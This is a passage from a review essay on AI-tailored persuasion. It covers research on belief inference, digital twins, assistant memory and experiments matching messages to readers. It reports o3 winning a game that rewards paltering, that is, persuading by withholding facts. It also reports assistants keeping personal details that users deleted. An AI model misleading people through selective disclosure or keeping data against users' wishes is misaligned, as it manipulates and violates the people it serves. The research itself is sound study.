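Tailoring would be more powerful if readers also examined agreeable claims less carefully. The classic evidence that they do comes from *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996). Participants spent longer on arguments that went against their own views, judged them weaker and came up with more objections to them.

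Some of this difference is reasonable. If you have good grounds for a belief, an argument against it probably contains a mistake, so it makes sense to look for one. People can also resist a message without examining it at length. Richter and colleagues cite research in which participants held on to their beliefs despite attempts to persuade them, even when they were distracted and had little interest in the subject, possibly because they used their existing attitude as a quick cue to reject the message.

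It is less clear that readers find it harder to spot falsehoods they agree with. In the studies Pfänder and Altay pooled, people doubted the other side's headlines more than their own side's, but were no better at telling which were true. Agreement seems to raise readers' acceptance of true and false claims alike more than it reduces their ability to tell them apart.

How much a reader trusts the source also affects which beliefs come to mind. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) in which participants learned to associate one kind of face with true messages and another with false ones. They then saw a face and a word, and had to say whether a second word was a noun or an adjective. After a face they distrusted, seeing the second word's opposite first ("hollow" before "full") helped them respond more than seeing a word with a similar meaning. Distrust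 seems to make people think of what contradicts a message. A reader who trusts a persuader may therefore think of fewer objections.

Readers may also lose track of where an agreeable claim came from. Mermelstein (2021), in *The mind's meta-data*, ran seven experiments with 1,681 people, who read stories from different sources. The stories contained ordinary ideas and ideas that violate basic expectations, such as a singing cactus. In the first experiment, participants better remembered who had told them the strange ideas than who had told them the ordinary ones. The advantage extended to places and dates, but memory of the speaker lasted better than memory of the place.

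Mermelstein sees this memory advantage as a defence against misinformation, since anyone who remembers the source of a dubious claim can reassess it later. If so, the advantage should apply to what people hear from others and not to what they tell others. One experiment found this, but two attempts to repeat it found the advantage in both cases. Part of the effect may be that strange things are memorable. Strange material such as a singing cactus is also very different from an unwelcome claim about shops' takings, so the finding may not apply to such claims.

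Even so, the result suggests that when a message fits what a reader already believes, its influence is also harder to correct later. If the shopkeeper learned that the council had picked its towns selectively, she would have to remember which of her beliefs came from the council, which would be easier if its report had surprised her than if it had seemed obvious.

### When the writer is a fluent AI model

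The researchers in these experiments wrote short sentences or stories and did not adapt them to anyone's beliefs. For the spelling tests, they chose sentences that nearly everyone would judge the same way. Most participants in the reading-time studies were psychology students, and no one risked more than a few euros or had to give up a belief they cared about. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a message written for a particular reader would get past the check.

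Marcus Kubsch's *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* extends the theory to AI models. Kubsch distinguishes between having a doubt and acting on it. Suppose the student who wonders why a ball bounces lower each time gets a more technical answer: by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so a little of its energy dissipates. This is wrong, because gravity returns on the way down all the energy it takes on the way up. But the student's quick check neither supports nor contradicts the answer, because the terminology goes beyond the everyday ideas that the question brought to mind.

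According to Kubsch, that gap should make the student cautious. She could search her memory more widely, ask someone else or leave the question open. But developers train models to produce answers that readers like, so the writing sounds authoritative whether or not the content is right. People tend to take fluent, confident language as a sign of competence, so the student may accept the answer because of how it sounds, even though she noticed it didn't quite fit.

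The reading experiments support this account's automatic check. There is also some evidence that people copy a chatbot's errors without reading them. Kubsch cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which students practised with a model that often got the problems wrong. Its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores as much as its logical errors did, although arithmetic errors should be much easier to catch.

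The claim that polished writing overrides a doubt the reader already has is still theory. Kubsch acknowledges that none of the learning studies measured whether individual students act on their doubts. Questionnaires ask people what they usually do, and when a test asks people to evaluate a text, it prompts the checking it is supposed to measure. The spelling tests can detect a doubt, but not what the reader does about it. Kubsch predicts that well-calibrated readers will look for outside help or suspend judgement when a doubtful claim is beyond their knowledge, while others will judge it by their impression of the source.

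Easier text may sometimes help readers notice errors. *Higher Instead of Lower Accessibility of Fiction Texts Increases Epistemic Vigilance* gave 102 psychology students an excerpt from the *Odyssey* with false statements and contradictions added. They read either a recent translation or a simplified version of it. As the title indicates, readers were more vigilant with the easier text, possibly because following the story took less effort and left them more attention for noticing mistakes.

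## How well language models can tell what a user believes

A persuader who wants every claim to fit a reader's beliefs has to know what those beliefs are. A chatbot can ask the user about their beliefs, work them out from what the user says, or guess them from other evidence, such as old chats or the user's age and country.

### Asking the user

The most direct way to learn what a user believes is to ask, as studies of conspiracy beliefs do by having participants write out their reasons. Even a direct answer is an imperfect guide, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Figures in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) imply that when about 2,000 Americans answered some survey questions a second time, they matched their earlier answers with about 82% accuracy, where an identical answer scores 100% and the largest possible miss scores 0%. Researchers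 often compare methods that guess people's answers against people's own consistency.

A model can also learn about someone by interviewing them. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model's estimates of five broad personality traits had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with scores from a standard questionnaire (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The paper compares this with 0.29 to 0.33 in an earlier study that used Facebook posts, and suggests that an interviewer does better because it can follow up on unclear answers.

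Participants rated the model's results and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even though the two agreed only moderately. People's sense of being understood is therefore weak evidence that a model knows what they think. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked users to rate a chatbot's guesses about their politics. One guess described a user's views as "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making". Few people would reject that description, so a persuader could learn almost nothing from it.

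### Picking up beliefs in conversation

People often reveal a belief without stating it. Someone who sees an error message and asks a chatbot to reinstall a program probably thinks the program is missing. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out such beliefs. It uses 390 scenarios in which a simulated user asks for help because of a mistaken belief. The model being tested had to describe the belief and the user's relevant background, such as expertise and preferences. A second model scored each description out of 100, and human experts agreed with its belief scores in about 87% of the cases they checked.

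These are the scores of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, when it saw only the request and when it also saw ten turns of earlier conversation:

| Subject | Belief, request only | Belief, ten turns | Background, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 42 | 67 | 44 |
| Culture | 68 | 70 | 36 |
| Software | 66 | 75 | 51 |
| Education | 43 | 63 | 36 |

Earlier conversation helped most with preferences and education, where beliefs vary more from person to person. The model described users' beliefs better than their backgrounds, probably because each request came directly from the mistaken belief.

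Models don't necessarily use what they can infer about a user. GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions scored 24 on average when the researchers simply asked it to help the user, and 37 when they told it to work out the user's belief and background first. A chatbot may likewise need explicit instructions before it fits its arguments to a user's beliefs.

Real people's beliefs are probably harder to infer than these users' beliefs. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the researchers discarded any that repeatedly failed their quality checks, including one for whether the conversation gave enough evidence of the user's belief.

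Models also infer a user's general political identity from their views on a single political topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), AI assistants did this when they placed scripted users on a political scale from 0 to 10. The inference is often reasonable, but it would mislead a persuader about anyone whose opinions don't follow party lines.

### Guessing from past chats and other traces

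Users seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated. About a third of the messages contained personal information, but only about one message in 200 expressed a political view.

The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves outright, then had an open-weight model guess facts about 1,057 people from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For voting preference, which the researchers tested on 212 Indian users, the model scored only 0.52.

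The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to guess that users were men if they discussed technical topics, American if they wrote fluent English, and young if they had current interests. It mistook about half of the women for men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A persuader relying on these guesses would often tailor messages to a stereotype instead of the actual user.

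Politics is easier to infer from people who argue online. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts from the forums Debate.org and Reddit and asked whether each writer was a Republican or a Democrat. From a single text, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. When they combined its most confident guesses about each person's non-political posts, the score reached 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. However, the Reddit users had won approval for their comments in a partisan forum, so they were probably easier to classify than most voters. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o.

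Some systems can use signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot its users' heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot replied in a different style, but the researchers did not test whether it had inferred anyone's state of mind correctly.

### Predicting a particular person's answers

A more direct test is whether a model can predict how someone will answer a question it hasn't seen them answer. Researchers call a model that imitates a specific person this way a digital twin.

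Average accuracy can make a digital twin look better than it is. Suppose half the residents of a town answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half answer 5. A model that predicts 4 for everybody has an average accuracy of 83%, but a persuader can't learn from its predictions which side anyone is on. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error because they stayed close to what people in general would answer.

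Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with people who had already answered more than 500 questions. Digital twins, which are language models given information about a particular person, predicted the new answers with 74.8% accuracy when given all of that person's earlier answers. Accuracy was 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts and 73.4% with no information about the person. The full twins were better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's actual answers, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

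Other studies report better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German survey and reached a correlation of 0.59. They predicted answers to questions from the same survey, which covers related matters such as work, family and household equipment, so one answer probably helped a lot in predicting another. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects as varied as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. A persuader's task may be closer to theirs, because a new claim can bring up beliefs the user has never discussed.

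A long conversation seems to reveal more about a person than demographics do. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a study by Park and colleagues, who used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to build a language-model "twin" of each person. The twins predicted participants' answers to a social survey 83% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for twins built from demographics.

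Selecting the relevant facts about a person can also improve a model's predictions. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-nano predicted people's exact answers 57% of the time from their full survey history. Its accuracy rose to 62% when it received a summary of the earlier answers relevant to each question.

### Why a trait doesn't settle which claims will fit

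Suppose a chatbot is trying to dissuade two users, Ana and Ben, from getting a new vaccine, and it correctly infers that both distrust drug companies. Ana distrusts them because she thinks they overcharge, and Ben because he thinks they hide bad results.

The chatbot could say that the manufacturer left reports of heart problems out of its trial. Ben finds that plausible, but it clashes with Ana's belief that regulators check trial data closely. The chatbot could instead say that the manufacturer recommends a second dose only to sell more. This fits what Ana believes, but Ben has read that the manufacturer sells this vaccine at cost. The chatbot can't tell from their shared distrust which claim to use with whom.

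A chatbot used to reassure them would have the same difficulty. A health ministry's study might satisfy Ana, but it would satisfy Ben only if he thinks the ministry is independent of the manufacturer. The wording could matter too, because it affects which beliefs come to mind. A sentence that mentions the manufacturer is more likely to remind Ben of his distrust than one that mentions only the ministry.

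Mistakes add up when an argument takes several steps. If each claim the chatbot picks has an independent 80% chance of fitting the user's beliefs, three in a row will all fit only 51% of the time. At 95% per claim, all three will fit 86% of the time. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can recover from a mistake by using the user's reply. If Ana objects that regulators would have noticed the missing reports, her objection reveals the belief that the chatbot had missed.

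### Finding out beliefs in order to persuade

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a task that tests whether a model will find out what someone believes when it needs to know this to succeed. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The target likes some of these effects and dislikes others, but knows only five of the nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and cannot lie.

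To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others, because a target who learns everything will choose a different proposal. The game therefore rewards paltering. In the original version, the target was a simple program that answered questions accurately but volunteered nothing. Some persuaders could see the target's information and preferences, and others had to ask.

OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see the target's beliefs and preferences, but it did not reliably beat chance when it had to discover them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the later model o3, then replaced the programmed target with people. The table gives the percentage of games each persuader won.

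| Target | o3, beliefs hidden | o3, beliefs shown | Humans, beliefs hidden | Humans, beliefs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 65 | 29 | 22 |
| People with assigned preferences | 51 | 66 | 34 | 35 |
| People with their own preferences | 43 | 94 | 37 | 54 |

o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders did when trying to persuade the program with hidden beliefs, and it revealed about twice as many facts. It asked people an average of about one question every two games, yet it persuaded them far more often than it had persuaded the program.

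People sometimes volunteered what they wanted to know or cared about, so o3 needed to ask less. The model may also have changed how much they cared about each effect. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of the hidden-belief conversations with people role-playing assigned preferences. A model can evidently persuade people without first learning much about their beliefs.

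The last row is suggestive because the persuader could see people's real answers to survey questions about the issue. But it rests on only 23 games with hidden beliefs and 18 with beliefs shown, and the gap between 43% and 94% was no longer reliable when the researchers included games they had excluded. Also, o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may ask better questions.

### What assistants remember

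Memory features let an assistant use what it learned about someone in earlier conversations. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that most major assistants turn them on by default. In June and July 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika details about invented people and then tested what the assistants had kept, which included details about health and family. The memory that users could view showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored, and all five still disclosed some details after the researchers had deleted everything.

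The notes that ChatGPT saves about its users contain fairly few beliefs. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 notes about real users. About half contained psychological information, but 73% of those recorded what the user wanted, and only 11% recorded a belief. Beliefs therefore appeared in about 6% of all notes. Many assistants now also search old conversations, where they can find more beliefs.

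Users rarely ask ChatGPT to save notes about them. ChatGPT made 96% of these notes unprompted, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues used a model to judge how well the notes matched what users had said. It classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

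In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it remarks by invented people. ChatGPT inferred these people's politics and adjusted its answers to match.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot over five days. The chatbot had a user profile from a long survey, summaries of the person's earlier sessions, or neither. People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to follow its advice. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalize may have caused this, rather than any knowledge of the user.

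The number of personal details people disclosed rose somewhat faster in the memory group, so such a chatbot would have more information about its users over time. The researchers did not measure how accurately either profile reflected people's beliefs.

### What would show that a model can avoid clashes

A convincing test would begin by having people rate how plausible they find a range of claims. A model that hadn't seen the ratings would talk to each person and then predict that person's ratings. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than both the average rating for each claim and a guess based on demographics. The model would then choose claims for each person, and the researchers would compare how often people rejected the claims chosen for them with how often they rejected claims chosen for someone else. Further ratings during the conversation would show whether the model's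 predictions changed when a person's beliefs did.

No published study seems to have done all this. Ruan and colleagues came closest to comparing people. Their models' solutions got worse when the models were given the beliefs and background of a different simulated user, but the models were helping the user, not persuading them. MindGames used real people in its later versions but recorded which proposal they chose, not which claims they found implausible.

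Without a test of how accurately the model identifies a user's beliefs, a small personalization effect is hard to interpret. Fitting claims to a person's beliefs may do little to persuade them, or the model may have had too little accurate information about those beliefs to tailor its claims.

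## Experiments with written messages matched to the reader

A personalization effect is simplest to study in advertisements, appeals and short texts, because the researchers control every word and readers can't reply. These formats are also a hard test for tailoring, because readers can't correct a wrong guess about them. Most of these experiments match the message to a trait, such as personality or party affiliation, rather than to anything the reader has said.

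### Matching before language models

Psychologists had run hundreds of experiments on matched messages before chatbots could write them. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 tests of messages matched to people's motivations. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) puts the meta-analysis's average correlation between matching and persuasion at about 0.20, while *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) puts it at 0.17. If half the readers in a test see the matched message, these correlations amount to about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations.

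That is a fairly large effect, but how to interpret it depends on what the other readers saw. A matched message will outperform a badly suited message more easily than a good message written for everyone.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used a much harder comparison. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people saw either basic information about a policy (the US Citizenship Act of 2021 or universal basic income) or one of many video advertisements about it. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw the basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that did best overall, or the one that the model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics.

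According to MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account, targeting on one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding more characteristics brought no further gain. The 70% is relative, so if the best single advertisement raised support by 3 points, a targeted one would raise it by about 5. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

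This is good evidence that trait-based tailoring can work better than a strong generic message. But Tappin and colleagues had already measured, on thousands of people, which arguments suited which readers. A chatbot that knows only a user's age and party has no such measurements, and campaigns rarely do either. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see whether an advertisement led to a sale, but a campaign finds it much harder to learn whether one changed somebody's vote.

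### Messages that language models matched to personality

Language models removed the need for a person to write each version. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants marked on an 11-point scale which advertisement in each pair was more effective, and then took a personality test.

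People tended to favour the advertisement written for their own end of the scale. A participant who was one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extravert's version. The figures were 0.36 for openness to experience (roughly, a taste for the new and unfamiliar) and 0.29 for conscientiousness, but there was no reliable effect for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, the three effects held but were smaller, between 0.16 and 0.29.

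GPT-3 could evidently write an advertisement that suited one personality better than another. Participants only compared two tailored advertisements, so this design can't show whether either was better than an ordinary one. Someone could also prefer one of them without being more likely to buy the phone. Matz and colleagues do report that personalized messages had more influence than non-personalized ones across all four studies, including in political appeals for climate action.

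Simchon and colleagues tested ten real political advertisements from Facebook on British participants. They used a language model to score how much each advertisement would appeal to people high in openness, and participants rated how persuasive they found each one on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by 0.07 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between an advertisement's score and the reader's own openness in a study of 440 people, and by 0.08 points in a study of about 800.

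The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements in high-openness and low-openness versions. Mismatch lowered persuasiveness ratings by only 0.01 points with GPT-3's versions, which was not quite statistically reliable, and by 0.03 points with ChatGPT's. The researchers calculated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would lift about 2,490 more readers in every 100,000 above the midpoint of the scale, and they note that smaller numbers can decide elections. However, the scale measures how persuasive readers found an advertisement, so the figure does not count changed votes.

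### Messages matched to demographics and politics

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read an argument of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written for one of four political positions. GPT-4 wrote some arguments with one to nine correct facts about the reader, some with incorrect facts, and some generic ones with none. Hackenburg and Margetts then measured what people thought about the issue.

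The table gives the increase in support over the control group, in percentage points.

| Topic | Correctly matched | Generic | Falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All four | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, the generic messages reliably beat the falsely matched ones, but the correctly matched messages did not differ reliably from either. On China and NATO, the correctly matched messages did reliably worse than the generic ones. None of the messages changed opinion on renewable energy, perhaps because nearly everyone already supported it. Each additional fact about the reader added 0.13 points, which could easily be chance, and no single attribute was more useful than the others.

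Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same whoever reads it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have been right about the average member of a group but written to a stereotype that put off members who didn't fit it. Readers also barely noticed the matching. Readers of a correctly matched message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say that the message they read would best persuade someone somewhat like themselves.

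The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as final. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), since they had tested only one model with one style of prompt, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

The next large experiment, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), did not detect a personalization effect. In May 2024, the researchers asked 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about politics in schools. GPT-4 then argued against each person's stated view, or for one side if the person was neutral. Some people read a generic message, and others read one written using their answers to about a dozen questions about their background and politics. Both kinds of message persuaded people to a similar degree. Across all the methods tested, the typical shift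 was between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected any difference between methods larger than about 1.5 points, so a smaller personalization effect remains possible.

### Advertisements, donations and climate policy since 2025

Newer experiments have used a wider range of messages. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 Americans a one-line advertisement for an invented phone. Either a person or GPT-3.5 had written it to appeal to people high in openness or high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. Readers high in openness rated how much they liked GPT-3.5's openness advertisement at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for other readers, and said they were more likely to buy the phone. The neuroticism version did slightly worse with the people it was meant for than with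 other readers, but the difference was not reliable.

This comparison is between different readers of the same advertisement. People who enjoy new things may like phone advertisements more regardless of the wording, so the openness result is weak evidence that the matching helped.

In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues dropped the personal information. They had newer models, including GPT-5, write advertisements using general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement and popularity, and paired each with a human-made advertisement. The 800 participants chose the AI version 59% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but if models now write better advertisements for everyone, a tailored message has to outperform a stronger generic one.

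Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. Each participant saw six short social media posts for six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one matched to the opposite profile. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, the opposite post would be one meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

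In the first study, 658 participants gave less to falsely matched posts than to generic ones, but correct matching did not raise donations. Correct matching did raise donations in the second study, where 642 participants gave 13.7% of the bonus to the average correctly matched post, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely matched one.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that matching worked in the second study because its human writers were addressing people like themselves, while the first study's writers had to address many different groups. This explanation can't account for any gain from matching among the AI posts, which were reused from the first study, and the gain did not differ reliably between human and AI posts. The two studies' results may differ partly by chance. Readers also saw all six posts on one page, and giving money to one charity left less for the others,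 so a small preference could show up as a gain for one post and a loss for another.

Of these experiments, a British one by Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, comes closest to matching readers' beliefs. They first had a representative sample choose between climate messages that combined different policies and ways of presenting them. They then built a single message from the most popular elements, such as investment in low-emission vehicles. They also trained a model on these choices to predict which elements each person would like, and used it to choose messages for people in a new sample.

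The single message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to about 52% and clearly outperformed the targeted messages. Targeting did better only among people who already favoured climate action. Sorace and colleagues also found that messages people were likely to dislike lowered support more than messages they were likely to enjoy raised it. They conclude that this kind of targeting is more useful for discouraging support for a policy than for building it.

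### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison message. On NATO, GPT-4's correctly matched arguments scored 4.7 points higher than the falsely matched ones and 2.8 points lower than the generic ones, and both differences were reliable. If the falsely matched arguments had been the only comparison, tailoring would have looked clearly successful. Simchon and colleagues, and Matz and colleagues in the iPhone studies, compared better matches with worse ones, so their results may partly reflect the harm done by a bad match.

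Tailoring can also make a message worse by displacing its best argument. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination, matched them to openness and to conscientiousness, and showed them to 189 people in China. Matching worked in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, the vaccine messages written for conscientious people.

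When the researchers read the messages, they found that the versions differed in content as well as style. The smartwatch advertisement for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments. The one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and mentioned few of its functions. Participants as a whole preferred the practical version. In a later study, Xu and colleagues told the model which features to mention in every version, and the matching effects became more consistent. A similar difference in content might explain why GPT-4's generic arguments about China did better than the tailored ones. GPT-4 may have been freer to use the strongest arguments when it didn't have to fit them to a particular reader, but nobody has tested this on those messages.

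The same experiments suggest that some tones suit a topic regardless of the reader. Participants strongly preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message to the adventurous one, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. If a study happens to match most of its readers to the more suitable tone, this general preference could look like a personalization effect.

Researchers also measure persuasion differently. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was, while Hackenburg and Margetts asked people their position on the issue. A committed environmentalist might rate a climate appeal very persuasive without changing her mind, because she already agreed with it, while an opponent might find it weak and still shift slightly towards its position. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that ratings of persuasiveness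 can overstate a message's real effect.

Ratings do have some value, though. Carrella and colleagues cite a long-running study by Ma and colleagues in which anti-vaping advertisements that people had rated as more persuasive left them less inclined to vape much later. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. But with a correlation of that size, a message's rating can still differ considerably from its effect. In the second donation study, readers rated GPT-4.5's matched posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts at 4.94, although matched posts as a group brought in more money.

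### Warning people that a message targets them

If matching works by making a message feel right, telling readers about it might make them more careful. Carrella and colleagues tested this with the same kind of British political advertisements. To be confident about which advertisements suited whom, they recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each participant rated five advertisements that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Before five of the matching ones, a pop-up that participants had to click to close warned that the advertisement might be targeting them. In the second and third studies, the warning said that the text's style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader, probably because of psychological microtargeting.

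The average ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

| Participants | Not matched | Matched, no warning | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning made no reliable difference in the first two studies and a barely reliable one in the third. Carrella and colleagues conclude that its effect was practically zero in all three because it stayed within 0.126 points, which they treated as negligible. That margin is wide, given that the effect of matching itself was only 0.15 to 0.21 points. In the third study, the warning removed more than a third of the advantage from matching. The evidence better supports the claim in the paper's title, that warnings fail to eliminate this advantage, than the claim that they do nothing.

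Matz and colleagues found a similar result with iPhone advertisements. They told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably changed how strongly people preferred the version that matched their personality.

Participants may not have had much reason to mind. Those in the first two warning studies had filled in the personality questionnaire themselves, and the researchers told them the information came from it. Carrella and colleagues note that people object more when a company has tracked them across websites or inferred something they never disclosed. They also suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that an advertisement suited them. The outcome was again a rating, so a participant could admit that an advertisement was well aimed and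 still decide to ignore it.

A warning about style also doesn't tell readers that facts may have been left out, which is what they most need to know. Telling the shopkeeper that the council's letter was written in a style she would like would give her no reason to ask about the towns it omitted. A warning that the sender had selected its facts to suit her might help more, but these experiments did not include one.

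### How far trait matching tests the argument about clashes

To test whether tailoring can get a claim past coherence checking, an experiment needs a claim that some readers would find implausible and a tailored message that replaces it with one they would accept. Few of these studies come close to meeting both conditions. An advertisement for a phone, for example, would contradict hardly anyone's beliefs. When Simchon and colleagues used language models, they asked the models only to rephrase an existing advertisement, so its claims were supposed to stay much the same.

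Argyle and colleagues tested messages that argued against people's views. To check what the tailoring had changed, they had a model summarize each message's main argument in one sentence and compared the summaries. The full texts of the generic and tailored messages differed noticeably, but their main arguments overlapped heavily. A reader who thought the generic argument implausible would usually have found much the same argument in the tailored version. The researchers saw this as a strength because they wanted to vary the presentation and hold the content steady. But it also means that the lack of a personalization effect is not evidence about what happens when the claims themselves change.

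Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 more freedom by telling it to tailor its arguments as well as its tone to the reader. But it had only demographic and political facts about each reader, and the digital twin studies showed that such facts predict an individual's views poorly. GPT-4's messages may therefore have avoided few clashes with readers' prior beliefs.

The British climate experiment changed the content of the messages, and its results are roughly what the theory predicts. People turned against messages containing policies they disliked, while messages containing policies they liked mostly strengthened existing support. But liking a policy is different from finding a claim believable. A driver may believe everything in a message about fuel taxes and still oppose them because she would have to pay.

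A better test would start from what the person has said. Velez and Liu moved in this direction when they asked people about the issues that mattered most to them and used a language model to write an argument against each person's stated position. They wanted to know whether attacking a deeply held view makes people hold it more firmly, rather than how much the tailoring adds.

A reader's position is also less informative than the reason for it. Two shopkeepers may both oppose closing their street to cars, one because her customers drive and the other because his deliveries come by van. A letter about takings argues against the position they share, but it answers only her objection. If the council sent each shopkeeper a letter about either takings or deliveries, chosen at random, the difference in effect between matched and mismatched letters would measure what the council gained by knowing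 their reasons. Adding a strong generic letter would separate that gain from the harm of a bad match. Some research on conspiracy beliefs has tried a single written message that answers a person's own reasons, but most experiments with written messages have not asked readers why they disagree. The small and inconsistent effects in those experiments are a reason to doubt that a persuader gains much from knowing someone's age, party or personality, but a much weaker reason to doubt that knowing the reader's objection would help.

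## Experiments with chatbots given personal information

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can correct a wrong guess about its reader once the reader objects. Researchers can study what personal information adds to such a conversation by varying only what they tell the model about the user at the start.

### The largest test

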